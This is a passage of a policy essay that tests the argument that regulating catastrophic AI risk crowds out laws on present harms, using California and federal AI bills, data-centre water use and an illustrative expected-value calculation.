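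Legislation on discrimination, one of the harms Lofgren had named, fared worse. Wiener's list included a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have made companies assess their automated decision tools. The bill originally covered housing and finance as well as jobs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that it eventually covered only employment, and that the legislature set it aside about 15 minutes before the session ended.

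Much of the effort the veto saved went into another law on catastrophic risk. Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most advanced models, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which followed their recommendations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its main duty still falls on large developers, so the objection about size evidently mattered less against a lighter law.

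| Year | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Bauer-Kahan's discrimination bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed | Most of 17 AI laws | Set aside at the end of the session |
| 2025 | SB 53 signed | Several union-backed AI bills vetoed | Postponed for a year |
| 2026 | Safety law for gene-synthesis companies signed | Seven of nine union-backed AI bills signed | Revived in a narrower form, with no final vote recorded by September 1 |

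If the priority argument were right about California, the discrimination bill should have done better when the legislature had less to do on catastrophic risk. The table can't really test this, because the legislature worked on both subjects every year. But the bill's known obstacle was business opposition. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns helped to stop it, and CalMatters (2025) mentioned more than 70 opponents. Rejecting SB 53 would not have led any of them to drop their opposition. The bill came back in August 2026, substantially narrowed, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) lists the bill's last recorded action as August 30, a day before the session ended.

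Laws on AI at work did better in 2026 because unions had political influence. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labour leaders had told Newsom his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. On the last day for signing bills, Newsom approved limits on the use of AI to dismiss workers. The same day, he signed a law requiring gene-synthesis companies to check their customers and what they ship (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). States enacted almost 150 of more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Some of those laws may have had little scrutiny, but legislatures can clearly pass laws on existing harms and laws on new risks in the same session.

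### Light-touch rules in Washington

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. California legislators from both parties objected that this would prevent states from dealing with many kinds of AI harm (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that Congress had long failed to protect consumers from new harms and would now stop the states from doing it (quoted in New York State Senate, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Supporters could hardly defend the proposal as putting known harms first, since it would have blocked state rules on those harms too.

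NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, takes a more careful position. It praises Representative Jay Obernolte and other members of a House task force for wanting rules about real outcomes, "not sci-fi fantasies". But it argues that many of the real harms, such as cyber theft, are already illegal, so new laws on them are unnecessary too. It would rather ensure that police and regulators have enough resources. NetChoice at least specifies where the effort should go, though Congress would still have to approve the funding.

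Obernolte later took up catastrophic risk himself. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described three bipartisan bills in September 2026, none of which had enough support to advance:

- Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
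- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

The most powerful opponents objected without comparing these dangers with a larger harm. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the warnings were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said that the government already had enormous power over the companies. If they are right about the danger, the bills have little to prevent, regardless of how much fraud or discrimination AI causes. Johnson's point about China is about a moratorium, which none of the three bills would impose.

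In October, Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as largely a positive step (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). After the November elections, Londono recommended light-touch rules that address "core concerns", because Trump would probably veto anything heavier (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). This position allows some regulation, and whether it is an example of the priority argument depends on which concerns count as core.

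Overriding state law creates a more direct conflict between the two kinds of harm than competition for attention does. Suppose Congress passed a weak law on catastrophic risk that also cancelled state laws on AI in hiring. Victims of discrimination would lose protection the day it took effect, even if legislators still had time to address their problems. The Obernolte and Trahan bill would override state laws on developing AI, so a rule on how employers use it might survive, depending on the wording. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026) argues that a federal law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

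Cantwell later released her own plan for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A liability law is partly a shared remedy, since it compensates people for present harms and gives developers a reason to prevent future ones. It does much less about a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

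Older harms can also be a reason for more regulation of AI. In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argued that AI relies on data brokers, social media, search engines and cloud computing, which Congress never properly regulated. They compare the result to badly written software, in which each new feature takes more work than the last until someone fixes the foundations. They want Congress to fill those gaps and create a new expert agency. This would take longer than passing one bill on frontier models, which matters if the danger is close.

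### Data centres and golf courses

Lofgren included environmental damage among the demonstrable harms of AI, but some people dismiss part of that damage, too, by pointing to something larger. In 2025 Andy Masley, a blogger who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, argued that public alarm about AI's water use was misplaced. By his figures, American data centres consumed about 50 million gallons a day on site, roughly 3 percent of what the country's golf courses used. Farms use far more than data centres or golf courses. The data centres' total is several times larger if it includes water consumed by the power stations that supply them, but it is still smaller than golf's.

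This is a convincing reply to someone who thinks chatbots are draining the country's water supply. People who use it against regulation may mean that data centres add little to national water use, that we tolerate golf and so should tolerate data centres, or that anyone who wants to save water should start with golf and farming.

But water is expensive to move, so a national total is a poor guide to shortages in a particular town. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Suppose a town can supply 10 million gallons a day and already uses 9 million. A data centre that needs 2 million, only about a tenth of one percent of what golf uses nationally, would leave the town a million short, and closing a golf course in Florida would not help.

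Within one river basin, however, the priority argument can be unusually strong. Water that a local farm stops using can go to the town, if the law and the pipes allow it. The data centre could also displace an existing use. If it replaced a farm that used 3 million gallons a day from the same supply, the town would use 8 million gallons a day and have more water to spare than before. The comparison is therefore a good argument against a uniform national limit on data centres' water use, but a poor one against a local permit that depends on the supply.

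Golf's water use is also a poor argument against making data centres report how much water they use, because without those reports a town can't compare a data centre's use with other local uses. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such a reporting bill in October 2025. His stated reason was the possible burden on companies and their customers, which doesn't depend on how much water golf courses use.

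### When extinction is the larger harm

Some people worried about extinction have instead ranked it above AI's existing harms. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, told CNN that the concerns of earlier critics at the company, including Timnit Gebru, were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Hinton was ranking the harms, which is different from opposing rules on the smaller ones. Wiener, who wrote California's main bills on catastrophic risk, also supported bills on deepfakes and discrimination.

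Anyone who did oppose those rules because extinction is worse would need the same premises as Lofgren. Suppose a legislature could drop a bill on chatbots and suicide that would save 20 lives, and spend the time on a bill about catastrophic risk. The extra time would make the second bill 1 percentage point more likely to pass, and the law would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected gain is:

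8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001 = 80 lives

Dropping the first bill therefore saves more lives than it loses if more than a quarter of the time actually goes to the second. If the extra time makes the second bill only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass, it saves at most 8 lives, and dropping the first bill is a mistake even if all the time goes to the second. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. They show that the enormous size of extinction isn't enough to decide the question, but can outweigh a very small effect on the probability.

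In practice, this reasoning is most likely to do damage when it is used to justify overriding state laws, because a supporter of a federal law on catastrophic risk might accept the loss of state consumer protections as minor by comparison. Roll Call reported that the clause overriding state laws in the Obernolte and Trahan bill had made the bill unpopular with some AI-safety advocates, so at least some of them don't accept that trade.

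### Other rules first, or no rules

People who use the comparison against the same bill may want very different things.

| Who | Opposed | Argument | Wanted instead | Did the effort reach the larger harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 letter | The summit's narrow focus | Priority | Action on present harms, and a say for the people affected | No test, since the summit went ahead |
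| Lofgren | SB 1047 | Priority, among other objections | Federal rules based on evidence | Much of it went into SB 53 |
| NetChoice | New laws on many AI harms | Priority | More resources for enforcing existing law | Only if Congress provides the money |
| People who cite golf courses | Rules on data centres' water | Small-addition, consistency or priority | Often nothing specific | Only if someone also limits golf or farming nearby |

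Lofgren said she firmly supported AI governance, and after the veto she repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that it should happen at the federal level. By contrast, the business group CalChamber publicised her letter in its own campaign against SB 1047 in August 2024 (CalChamber, 2024), and two years later led the opposition to SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), CalChamber objected to broad definitions and undefined standards. Wiener had already told Lofgren in 2024 that several technology companies opposing his bill, SB 1047, also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms.

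CalChamber's argument could be sound even if CalChamber never cared about present harms. It may never have cared, although a group can have honest objections to two different bills. But its newsletter repeated the argument in Lofgren's letter, so either both were sound or neither was. Whether SB 1047 would have taken effort from work on discrimination depended on California's legislators and agencies, not on who raised the question.

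A speaker's motive does help in estimating *f*, the share of the saved effort that reaches the larger harm. A group that opposes rules on both kinds of harm won't help pass a law on the larger harm after defeating one on the new risk. A legislator who voted against SB 1047 hoping that CalChamber would then support a law on AI at work would have been disappointed when it campaigned against SB 947.
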